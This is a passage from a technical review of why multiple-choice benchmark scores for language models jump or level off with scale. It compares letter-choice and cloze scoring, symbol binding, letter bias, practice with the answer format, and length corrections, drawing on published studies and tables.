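where c and α are constants and α is negative. This probability rises smoothly towards 1. If a task counts an answer as correct only when all L of its tokens are correct, and errors are independent, accuracy is about p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly over the same range, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Errors in real models are not independent, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge, but the approximation gives curves of the right shape.

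They tested this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest model size when they counted only exact answers, but improvement was gradual when they counted the token edits needed to correct the same outputs. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models got some problems right, but so few that accuracy could easily have been zero on a smaller test.

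They then looked at BIG-Bench, where more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the correct option is the most probable. They also took tasks where LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs were public, showed jumps under the multiple-choice grade. When they rescored these tasks with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

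Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to classify handwritten characters, and accuracy improved gradually with size. When they gave credit only for getting every image in a set right, the curve resembled GPT-3's published jump on MMLU. This shows that a metric can produce such a curve, but not that it did so on MMLU. A letter answer is normally a single token, so the p^L argument, which depends on getting a series of tokens right, does not apply. Each question still has a threshold between right and wrong, but averaging over questions smooths out the jumps unless many questions cross their thresholds at about the same scale.

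The paper concludes that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be artefacts, a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. It explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Why a continuous score is not always enough

The LaMDA result suggested that the Brier score could fix irregular multiple-choice curves. The 2024 study by Schaeffer, Miranda, Koyejo and others found that it does not do so reliably, since its correlations with compute were weak and almost the same as those of the correct answer's share. The 2023 paper looked at whether a few benchmark-level curves had visible jumps, while the 2024 study looked at whether scores on individual questions rose with compute. The two results are compatible because a score can change by small amounts and still move in the wrong direction.

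In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues argued that some thresholds are real. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted performance on 12 benchmarks against training loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. On eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag and the reading test RACE, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval and two versions of a set of school mathematics problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

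To check whether right-or-wrong scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct choice and with the Brier score. The probability began to improve only once the loss had passed the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement did not reflect any knowledge of the answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each letter a quarter scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score without learning anything about the questions. Only scores below 0.75 are better than guessing, and the models reached those only after the threshold.

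They applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA result. Assuming that the published Brier scores were divided by the number of options, they calculated what guessing would score on each of the four tasks. Only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing. By this account, the curves were smooth because the smaller models were getting closer to giving every option equal probability, and the ability still appeared only at the largest size.

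Du and colleagues also object to scoring only the correct answer, as BPB does. Xia and colleagues had earlier found that the perplexity of the correct options improved smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. But the perplexity of the wrong options also fell during training, and the two perplexities diverged only near the end. A multiple-choice test is meant to measure whether a model can tell correct options from incorrect ones, and the loss on the correct option alone can't show that. The objection is sound if the aim is to measure that ability, but weaker if the aim is to find an early signal that a model is learning relevant material.

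MMLU accuracy rose gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends but does not jump. The threshold loss of 2.2 applies only to this tokenizer and training text, because both affect the loss. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU has a threshold and RACE does not because MMLU is harder, but they did not test this. The flat part of the MMLU curve remained when they rescored the answers with a continuous metric. However, they kept the question format the same, so their result does not show whether the flat part would remain if the prompt did not show the options.

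Abrupt change also appears in tasks that are not multiple choice. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models tested on longer additions than they had trained on. Runs that differed only in their seed fell into separate clusters of good and bad results. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so thresholding alone had not created them. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists several studies that found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and inside the models. It concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

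Irregular curves are also common outside the cases that started the dispute. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%) as loss on general text fell. On the others, performance got worse, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites this figure and says that choosing metrics carefully can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it.

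The 39% applies only to one set of experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared the results on ten of the tasks with another group's results. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the original experiments but improved cleanly in the other group's. The original experiments used fewer answer options per question, and having fewer wrong options could change the shape of an accuracy curve. But the models and the wording of the questions also differed, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

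## Why letter-choice scores stay at chance and then jump

In the letter format, a model has to connect the option it favours with a letter. It acquires this skill late, and until then, what it has learned about law or medicine makes no difference to its score. Accuracy can jump once the model acquires the skill, because every question depends on it.

### From an option to its letter

To answer the question about Earth's core in the letter format, a model has to read the four options, judge which fits the question, find its letter, and make that letter the most probable next token. Cloze ranking tests only whether the model can judge which option fits.

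A rough calculation shows how much depends on the last steps. Suppose a model recognises the correct option on a share k of the questions and guesses on the others. Suppose also that it turns its choice into the right letter on a share b of the questions and outputs a random letter on the rest. If the two are independent, its expected accuracy with four options is

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 × k × b

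When b is 0, accuracy is 25% for any value of k. A model could go from recognising 10% of the answers to recognising 40%, and its letter score would stay at 25%. If b then rose quickly to 1, accuracy would climb to 55% without the model learning anything new about the subjects.

### The Chinchilla models

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) separated the two abilities in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, using Chinchilla, a family of language models from Google DeepMind. They ran three sizes of the model on MMLU with five worked examples and scored each size both by the letter and by the text of the answer. They also wrote a synthetic letter test that needs no factual knowledge.

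| Model size | MMLU accuracy by letter | MMLU accuracy by answer text | Synthetic letter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% | Chance |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% | Chance |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% | Well above chance |

The 7-billion-parameter model's score of 32% is modest, but too far above chance to be luck. Random guessing on about 14,000 questions typically scores within half a percentage point of 25%.

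A typical question in the synthetic test asks which option corresponds to "concent" and offers "concent", "confi", "rout" and "cand". The model only has to find the matching string and give its letter. The two smaller models had an average loss of 2 bits, the same as an even guess among four letters. They had therefore learned to reply with A, B, C or D, but their probabilities contained no information about which letter was right. A continuous score for the letter would have been as flat as accuracy. Du and colleagues likewise found that the flat part of the MMLU curve remains when the metric is changed.

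Most of the jump between 7 and 70 billion parameters came from the larger model being much better at the questions themselves. Accuracy in the table rose by 42 points when scored by letter and by 33 points when scored by text. Judging by its text score, the 7-billion model's inability to pick the letter lowered its accuracy by only about six points. The letter format hid the start of the improvement, so the 7-billion model looked no better than the 1-billion one. No sizes between 7 and 70 billion were tested, so the results can't show how abrupt the change was.

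### Symbol binding

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, called the missing skill multiple choice symbol binding, the ability to associate an option with the symbol that stands for it. In their example, GPT-3 chose A when the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order. It chose A again when French beans came first and pizza last, so its answer changed from pizza to French beans because the options were reordered.

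Robinson and colleagues measured the skill by asking each question with its options in every possible order, or 24 orders for four options. For each question, they found the option the model chose most often and calculated the share of orders in which it chose that option. A model that binds perfectly scores 100% even if it is wrong every time, because the score measures consistency, not knowledge. A model that always answers A scores 25%, since each option comes first in six of the 24 orders. They treat 25% as the baseline, although a model that picked at random each time would score about 35%, because one option would usually be chosen more than six times by chance.

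On 100 science questions from the OpenBookQA benchmark, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. Codex and the largest InstructGPT scored far higher, and GPT-3 scored about half as high as those two. OpenAI made both Codex and InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further, Codex on computer code and InstructGPT on following instructions.

The differences in binding matched the differences in accuracy. On the full OpenBookQA benchmark, GPT-3 scored 57.4% under the best version of cloze ranking and 41.4% with letters. InstructGPT and Codex did better with letters, rising from 58.4% to 77.4% and from 65.6% to 83.0%, respectively. Each model's better format was the same on a story-completion test and a reading test.

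Robinson and colleagues concluded that evaluators should use letters for models that can match letters to options. Cloze ranking mixes up how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as a piece of English. If the question is which line comes from *Macbeth*, the correct line may rank lower because its wording is unusual. Cloze ranking also needs a correction for length and a separate run of the model for each option, and it doesn't let the model compare the options. Codex did better with letters on 16 of 20 benchmarks, with an average advantage of 9.7 points across all 20.

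These are good reasons to use letters for a strong finished model, but they don't apply to a scaling curve, which normally includes small models that lack the skill. Even GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did worse with letters on all three benchmarks that Robinson and colleagues used to compare the models.

### When the skill appears during training

During the training of OLMo-7B-0424, letter-choice accuracy stayed at chance until around 400 billion tokens. It then overtook cloze-ranking accuracy, which had levelled off, and finished well above it.

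Gu and colleagues found the same crossover when they ranked 15 finished models by strength. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest scored near chance with letters and above chance under cloze ranking. Llama 3 70B, at the strong end, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% under cloze ranking. One reason cloze scores are limited is that some options, such as "none of the above", make no sense without the others. OLMo's cloze curve therefore levels off partly because of the format, and the levelling off doesn't mean that OLMo had stopped learning.

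The MMLU curve alone can't show what changed at 400 billion tokens, because a high score requires both knowledge and the ability to answer by letter. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) removed the need for knowledge by using questions that state the answer. For example, a question states that corn is yellow, then asks what colour corn is and offers four lettered colours. All the models they tested scored 100% when they could answer with the word for the colour, so any errors with letters came from the format. To keep a bias towards one letter from inflating the score, the researchers put the correct colour in each of the four positions and averaged the results.

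They ran this test on checkpoints of Olmo 0724 7B, a later model in the same series. Accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Some checkpoints that passed still did badly on harder benchmarks. This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn to answer by letter in a short stretch of training, separately from learning the subject.

The probability the model gave the correct letter kept growing long after accuracy had reached its ceiling. The correct letter ranked first by a small margin at 100,000 and 200,000 steps, and received nearly all the probability only after much more training. On harder benchmarks, the margins were still small at the final checkpoint, even on questions the model got right.

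### Deciding on an option and then finding its letter

Several groups have looked inside models that can answer with letters. These models process text in layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues traced 80% of the direct positive effect on the correct letter to 45 components, 32 of them attention heads. The most informative were what they called correct letter heads, which attend to the letter of the correct option at the last token before the answer and copy it to the output.

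The heads seemed to find that letter partly by its position in the list, such as second. This explanation worked well for options labelled A to D, but only partly when Lieberum and colleagues used random letters. Mostly the same components were responsible on the synthetic test, so they appear to handle the letter regardless of the question's subject.

Wiegreffe and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on two versions of a question with the correct option in different positions, then copied part of the model's internal state from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the copied part matters for choosing the letter. In an instruction-tuned Olmo model with 32 layers, the choice depended mainly on layer 24 and, within it, on a single attention head. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, the Olmo and Qwen models they studied first raised the probability of A, B, C and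 D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only in later layers.

If so few components produce the skill, a model might plausibly gain it quickly once they form. But both studies looked mainly at the last token of the prompt, by which point a model may already have selected an option. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, also examined the earlier tokens, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy questions and a variant of the colour task.

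Wong and colleagues mainly used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a model's internal state. One probe used the state at the end of each option to predict whether that option was correct. It did well from the middle layers onward. Although they trained it only on ARC-Easy, it also picked the right option every time on the colour task in the middle and late layers.

Right after the last option, before the word "Answer", a second probe could already predict which of the four options the model would select. To test whether the model had selected an option or a letter, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters and left the options in place. Right after the options, the probe could still identify the position of the winning option but not its new letter. Near the end of the prompt, it could identify the new letter but not the position. They conclude that the models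 first select an option and then bind it to a letter.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so they also edited the internal states, replacing only the part that the second probe reads with the corresponding part from another run. The edit had almost no effect on the answer when made right after the options, but a strong effect when made at the last token before the answer. This is consistent with the model making a decision early and converting it into a letter late, but the early signal might also be a by-product that plays no part in the answer.

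Another experiment suggests that the stages overlap. Wong and colleagues edited the signal for "this option is correct" at the end of individual options. After they moved the letters, an edit that matched options by letter restored 87% of the original preference in the Llama model and 45% in Qwen, while matching by content restored almost none. Some information tied to the letter is therefore already present while the model is processing the options.

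The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that a mark of correctness on each option can't be the only mechanism, because in some cases the model can't make such a mark. For example, a model reads from left to right, so if the question comes after the options, it can't mark any option as correct while reading them. Yet the attention heads examined in the post appear to work similarly in those cases.

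Under the two-stage account, a model that completes the first stage but fails at the second could have an answer and still score at chance. However, Wong and colleagues tested only two instruction-tuned models, which can already complete both stages, so applying their account to small models or early checkpoints is an extrapolation.

### Preferences for particular letters

A model that can't connect options with letters still has to give some letter the highest probability, and it often favours the same letter on nearly every question. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured this preference with prompts that contained four lettered options, all reading "choice", but no real question. All five models tested favoured A, wherever it appeared in the list.

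They then split MMLU by the correct letter. GPT-2 was almost always right when the answer was A and almost always wrong otherwise. Its overall accuracy was 23.1%, the same as the average share of A answers across MMLU's subjects. The average share of D answers is 27.0%, so a model that switched from always answering A to always answering D between two checkpoints would gain about four points without learning anything. A change of that size can put spurious bumps in the flat part of a curve and reorder small models that all score between 23% and 27%.

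Preferences for particular letters can also distort the scores of models that have learned to use letters. Moore and colleagues rearranged MMLU's options so that the correct answer never fell under a chosen letter. Mistral scored 51.2% when the answer was never D and 27.3% when it was never A, although the questions and options were the same. Llama 3's scores ranged only from 56.0% to 62.9%. Moore and colleagues propose reporting the lowest of the four scores, because a model that always answers with one letter then scores close to zero instead of 25%.

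The prompts in these tests had no worked examples. Worked examples usually raise accuracy, and Robinson and colleagues found that they also make models more consistent when the options are reordered. The effect may therefore be smaller in the usual MMLU setup, which includes five examples.

A fixed preference for one letter can produce a jump alone. Suppose a model's judgement of the content adds an amount s to the score of the correct letter on every question it knows, while a preference for A adds 1 to the score of A on every question. As long as s is below 1, the model always answers A and its accuracy is about 25%. When s passes 1, the model starts getting all the questions it knows right, so accuracy jumps even if s has grown slowly and steadily. The jump occurs because the preference sets the same threshold for many questions. Real questions would differ in s, which would spread the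 jump out, but the margins that Wiegreffe and colleagues saw at early checkpoints were small enough that a preference could easily decide the answer.

In this example, a continuous score would show s growing before the jump. The smaller Chinchilla models showed no such growth on the synthetic test. Flat letter-choice accuracy can therefore mean either that the model's judgement is too weak to overcome a habit or that it doesn't affect the choice of letter at all.

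### Whether scale or practice causes the jump

Lieberum and colleagues suspected that choosing the right letter is an easy task for a neural network, and that models learn it late because multiple-choice questions are rare in ordinary training text. A model may have to train on a great deal of text before it has seen enough of them. Larger models tend to rise above chance first, which makes the skill look as if it needs scale.

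Comparisons of models of similar size but different training support this. InstructGPT and Codex bind answers to letters far better than the GPT-3 model they started from. In tests by Gu and colleagues, StableLM2-1.6B scored higher with letters than under cloze ranking on five of ten benchmarks, including MMLU, while Falcon-7B, more than four times its size, did so on none. StableLM 2's developers had rewritten some of its training data to look more like question answering.

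The two versions of OLMo-7B are a similar pair. The first did better under cloze ranking on all ten benchmarks. The second, OLMo-7B-0424, had instruction data added to its training text and did better with letters on six of the ten. Its developers advertised a 24-point improvement on MMLU, but the gain is only 13.9 points, from 40.5% to 54.4%, when Gu and colleagues' scores are compared using each model's better format. A good part of the advertised improvement therefore probably came from the second model's greater ability to answer with letters.

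Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested the idea on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about an evaluation during training, such as adding question-answering templates to the data. The term doesn't cover training on the test questions themselves. They regard training on the test task as legitimate or at least unavoidable.

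They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when technical reports began to mention such practices, and fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the chance level, C is the training compute, and c is the point on the logarithmic compute scale where accuracy starts to rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. On MMLU with letter choices, θ was 7.3 points.

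Next, they gave every model the same extra training (fine-tuning), with three passes through about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, 30 million tokens in all. Older models gained much more than newer ones, often going from chance to well above it, and the gap on MMLU shrank to 0.5 points. In a separate check, they fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The gap was 8.6 points, similar to the one between old and new models, and it also disappeared once every model had the extra training.

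Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of three benchmarks to find out whether newer models had learned more about the subjects or only about the format. They added lettered options to ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which evaluators usually score by cloze ranking. They also scored MMLU by cloze ranking.

| Benchmark | Gap under cloze ranking | Gap with letters | Gap with letters after equal fine-tuning |
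|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |

The newer models had a large advantage only when they had to answer with letters. If they had memorised leaked test questions, they would probably have done better under cloze ranking too. So at equal compute, they seem to have been better at the letter format but hardly more knowledgeable.

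The fine-tuning also changed how much training compute the models needed before accuracy jumped. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored the older models on MMLU at several points during fine-tuning and estimated the training compute at which accuracy began to rise. They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for.

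| Practice questions | Compute where accuracy starts to rise | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10^22 operations | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 0.95 |

After training on 64,000 practice questions, models began to score above chance at about 1/23 of the original compute. In the Pythia family, the smallest model to beat chance had 410 million parameters instead of 6.9 billion. Based on their average length, the practice questions total about 19 million tokens, whereas OLMo-7B-0424 needed some 400 billion tokens of mostly ordinary text to rise above chance. The metric can't explain this shift, since it was accuracy both with and without the practice questions. The sharp rise also remained when the original models were scored with the Brier score instead.

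This is strong evidence that practice with the format largely determines where the jump occurs. Scale also matters, because the smallest models were still at chance after 64,000 questions. Robinson and colleagues likewise found that Curie, a smaller InstructGPT model, was no better than GPT-2 at matching answers to their letters, despite its instruction training. Larger models seem to need less practice. The fine-tuning questions may also have taught the models some of the facts tested by MMLU, which would exaggerate the effect of practice with the format. But 30 million tokens can't contain much of what a 57-subject exam covers.

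Practice may also explain why Du and colleagues found a common loss threshold for models of different sizes. They trained all their models on the same mixture of text, so models at the same loss had probably learned about as much from any multiple-choice questions in it. If the mixture had more such questions, scores should rise above chance at a higher loss, and so earlier in training.

### Whether the onset depends on the seed

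A training curve such as OLMo's comes from one run, and a run with a different seed might rise above chance earlier or later. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports the closest test of this on MMLU. To avoid full training, the researchers took Qwen2.5 models, randomly reset the final attention layer and the output layer, and trained the models again on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture.

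When 5% of the training mixture was multiple-choice questions, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models ended near 0% accuracy. Above 20%, all of them reached about 25% or better. At 10%, runs that differed only in their seed split into two groups, one near 0% and the other at or above 25%. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, while the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster. So the seed determined whether a model learned the format only when the amount of multiple-choice training was close to the minimum needed. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models learned the format with the 10% mixture, but they also made five passes through the data, compared with two for the smaller models.

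The experiment differs from ordinary training in two relevant ways. First, the models had already learned the letter format once, and most of their layers kept what they had learned. Second, the unsuccessful runs scored near 0% because they didn't produce a valid letter, whereas the small Chinchilla models had learned to produce letters but couldn't tell which one was right.

Full training runs are available for simpler skills. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model sees the numbers from 1 to 9, then the same sequence up to 8, and has to continue with 9. The models that learned this did so abruptly, at a point in training that varied with the seed, and some of the smaller models never learned it. All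 ten runs succeeded at each of the two sizes 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned the task earlier on average.

The jump coincided with a change in where certain attention heads attended. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint just before the jump, it recovered most of the later performance. None of their tasks used lettered options, but answering with a letter also depends on a few heads that find an earlier token and copy it, so when this ability appears in training could well vary between seeds in the same way.

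*PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty Pythia training runs, reports a much more consistent onset on ordinary benchmarks, with models beginning to give non-random answers at around step 1,000 across tasks and seeds. This finding probably doesn't apply to the letter format, since the Pythia models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested were all still at chance on lettered MMLU at the end of training. So if a developer trains one model on each of two data mixtures and one rises above chance earlier in the letter format, the developer can't assume that the data made the difference.

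## Rewriting a benchmark so that the options are not shown

A developer who removes the options from the prompt can get useful scores from a model that hasn't yet learned to answer with letters. The questions and correct answers stay the same. But the developer has to decide how to rewrite the prompt, which questions to keep and how to compare answers of different lengths, and these decisions can change accuracy by more than 10 points.

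### Converting MMLU

When Gu and colleagues convert an MMLU question, they delete the lettered options and change the expected continuation from a letter to the answer's text, such as "1" instead of B for an algebra question. They also end each of the five worked examples with the answer's text, because a model given examples that end in letters would probably continue with a letter. The examples also show what kind of answer the questions need. In MMLU's moral scenarios, each question describes two actions and the options are pairs such as "Wrong, Not wrong" (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *None of the Above, Less of the Right*). Without options or worked examples, the prompt would not show that the answer should take this form. Gu and colleagues keep MMLU's original instruction line, so the rewritten prompt still refers to multiple-choice questions although it contains no options.

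HellaSwag's task is to continue a text, so its prompt also omits "Question:" and "Answer:". WinoGrande, a test of what an ambiguous sentence refers to, needs a different conversion. In one item, John moves a couch from the garage to the backyard to create space, and the next sentence reads "The ___ is small". The evaluator fills the blank with "garage" and then with "backyard", and compares the probability of "is small" after each.

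Minor changes to the prompt had little effect on accuracy. Gu and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks with the prompt slightly reworded, with three of the five worked examples replaced, and with both changes. The average score across all versions differed from the standard score by at most 1.4 points.

### Questions that depend on their options

Some questions make no sense without their options. Options such as "none of the above" also make no sense without the other options, and these are easier to count. Tam and colleagues found "none of the above" among the choices in 352 MMLU questions (2.5%), including a third of the conceptual physics questions. *None of the Others* (2025) reports a search that also covered "all of the above" and similar phrases. Excluding the matches left 13,470 of the usual 14,042 questions, so about 4% had an option of this kind.

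Questions that depend on their options are much more common. In *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*, Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (2024) asked GPT-4 whether someone could answer each question without the choices. "Which of the following statements is true?" fails this test, while a question about the value of a Python expression passes. They checked 100 rejected questions by hand and found that about 40 were answerable, often ones containing "which of". They therefore had GPT-4 rate the rejected questions from 1 to 10 and restored those that scored at least 5. This left 7,784 MMLU questions, or 55%.

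Stricter filters keep fewer questions. *Shared Doubt* (2026) removed every question containing a blank to fill in or words such as "following" or "options", and used GPT-4.1 to rate how answerable the questions were. Its English results for Llama 3.1 8B cover 4,077 questions. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) used a text search to filter MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. They also dropped questions that didn't end in a period or question mark, which left 7,130 of 12,032. They acknowledge that this probably discarded some usable questions.

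A search for a few phrases can also miss problem cases. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to screen 4,958 medical questions and flag, among others, those that ask for the false statement. Such questions are awkward for bits-per-byte because the correct answer is a false sentence. As a model learns more medicine, it may assign that sentence a lower probability, unless it also takes account of the word "false" in the question.

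Gu and colleagues keep all 14,042 questions when they remove the options. This is easier to defend for cloze ranking than for written answers. Even for a question like "Which of the following statements is true?", a capable model may well give the true statement a higher probability than the false ones. Myrzakhan and colleagues' filter for questions that suit written answers kept only 39% of HellaSwag, because a story can continue in many ways. Cloze ranking still works well on HellaSwag because the evaluator compares only four endings.

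### Correcting for length

Without a correction for length, cloze ranking favours short options. Gu and colleagues compare four rules for ranking an option a after a question q:

- No correction: log P(a | q)
- Per token: log P(a | q) / number of tokens in a
- Per character: log P(a | q) / number of characters in a
- Division by the probability without the question: log [P(a | q) / P(a | "Answer:")]

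For the last rule, the evaluator runs the model again with only the word "Answer:" as the prompt. Comparing the answer's probability in the two runs shows how much more probable the question makes it. Papers call this rule PMI, for pointwise mutual information.

In one of Gu and colleagues' worked examples, the question is which skin surface produces the most heat when George rubs his hands together. With the invented numbers below, each rule picks a different option, shown in bold. Lower is better in every column except the last. The character counts include the space before the answer, as in OLMES.

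| Option | Tokens | Characters | Loss in bits | Bits per token | Bits per character | Loss after "Answer:" only | Bits saved by the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry palms (correct) | 3 | 10 | 13 | 4.33 | 1.30 | 23 | **10** |
| Wet palms | 3 | 10 | **12** | 4.00 | 1.20 | 20 | 8 |
| Palms covered with oil | 5 | 23 | 18 | 3.60 | **0.78** | 25 | 7 |
| Palms covered with lotion | 6 | 26 | 21 | **3.50** | 0.81 | 28 | 7 |

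The two long options score well per token and per character because words like "covered with" are easy to predict once the phrase has begun. For plain English text, the per-character rule is the same as choosing the option with the lowest bits-per-byte.

The rules also give quite different scores on real benchmarks. The table shows the average cloze accuracy of Gu and colleagues' 15 base models, which range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

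| Benchmark | No correction | Per token | Per character | PMI | OLMES rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39.5% | 41.9% | 42.2% | 42.2% | Per character |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7% | 46.4% | 47.3% | 49.0% | PMI |
| OpenBookQA | 33.0% | 44.2% | 42.5% | 54.1% | PMI |
| HellaSwag | 57.5% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 61.2% | Per character |
| PIQA | 76.8% | 77.3% | 77.6% | 64.1% | Per character |

On OpenBookQA, Pythia-1B scored 20.2% without a correction, below the chance level of 25%, and 40.4% with pointwise mutual information (PMI). OLMES uses PMI for this benchmark, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA because their answers often contain unexpected wording, such as "whirlpool bath" where a model would be more likely to write "bathtub". PMI corrects for this by comparing each answer's probability after the question with its usual probability.

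For MMLU, ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, a test about social situations, OLMES divides each option's log-probability by its length in characters. This usually gave the highest scores, takes less compute than PMI, which needs a second run, and was already available in common evaluation software. OLMES makes no correction on BoolQ, where the answers are "yes" and "no". Dividing by characters slightly raised some models' BoolQ scores, but only because "yes" is one letter longer than "no". WinoGrande needs no correction either, since the scored text is the same for both options.

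Gu and colleagues chose these rules partly because they gave high accuracy, which isn't quite the right criterion for a scaling curve. On MMLU, PMI gave the highest accuracy for eight of the 15 models, including all the smallest ones, while the five strongest scored higher with per-character normalization. The gap between Pythia-1B and Llama 3 70B is therefore 29.6 points with per-character normalization and 27.1 with PMI. A developer who picked the best rule for each model would flatten the curve slightly.

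### Why cloze scores level off

Even with the best correction, strong models do much worse on many benchmarks when the prompt omits the options. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 70B's error rate was nearly five times as high under cloze ranking as with letters. Cloze ranking also narrows the differences between strong models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 2 13B by 26.4 points with letters but by only 12.8 under cloze ranking.

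Options such as "none of the above" account for little of the drop in accuracy. Llama 3 70B scored 19.1 points lower on MMLU when the prompt left out the options, and only about 4% of the questions have an option that refers to the others.

A more general problem is that many questions ask for the best of the available answers. A model that isn't shown the options can't compare them, and it may produce a better explanation than any of them. The wording of the options also matters. If a model gives most of its probability to "bathtub", that doesn't help when the correct option is "whirlpool bath". When the options are visible, the model only has to recognise that the two mean roughly the same. Gu and colleagues note that a hybrid format, which shows the options but scores the answer text, usually gives a result between the other two. Seeing the options therefore seems to explain part of the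 gap.

Part of the gap may also come from inflated letter scores. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 87% on HellaSwag, so the options alone contain clues to the answer. However, this model was trained to find such clues, and ordinary models may use them less. The clues could also raise scores under cloze ranking if wrong options tend to read less naturally.

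### Tasks that favour letters and tasks that favour cloze ranking

Showing the options doesn't always help. *Models Know Models Best*, from early 2026, compares the two formats on 22 Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. The prompts had no worked examples and the cloze scores use the per-token correction. These are the average accuracies:

| Benchmark | Letter format | Cloze ranking |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% |
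| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% |

The researchers attribute the pattern to differences between the tasks. HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande require a natural continuation, which base models learn to produce, while the other five often require comparing options. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by rewriting the same questions as continuations.

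The setup probably exaggerates some of the gaps. Gu and colleagues' older models, prompted with five worked examples, averaged 65.3% on CommonsenseQA under cloze ranking with the same per-token correction, compared with 39.7% here. Giving the 22 models up to ten examples narrowed the gaps between formats but often didn't close them.

Which format gives the higher score also depends on the strength of the model. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B scored 91.6% on PIQA with letters and 83.1% with cloze ranking, but did almost equally well in both formats on HellaSwag. Qwen2.5-72B did better on HellaSwag with letters, scoring 97.5%. On a continuation task, therefore, most models can score higher with cloze ranking while the strongest score higher with letters.

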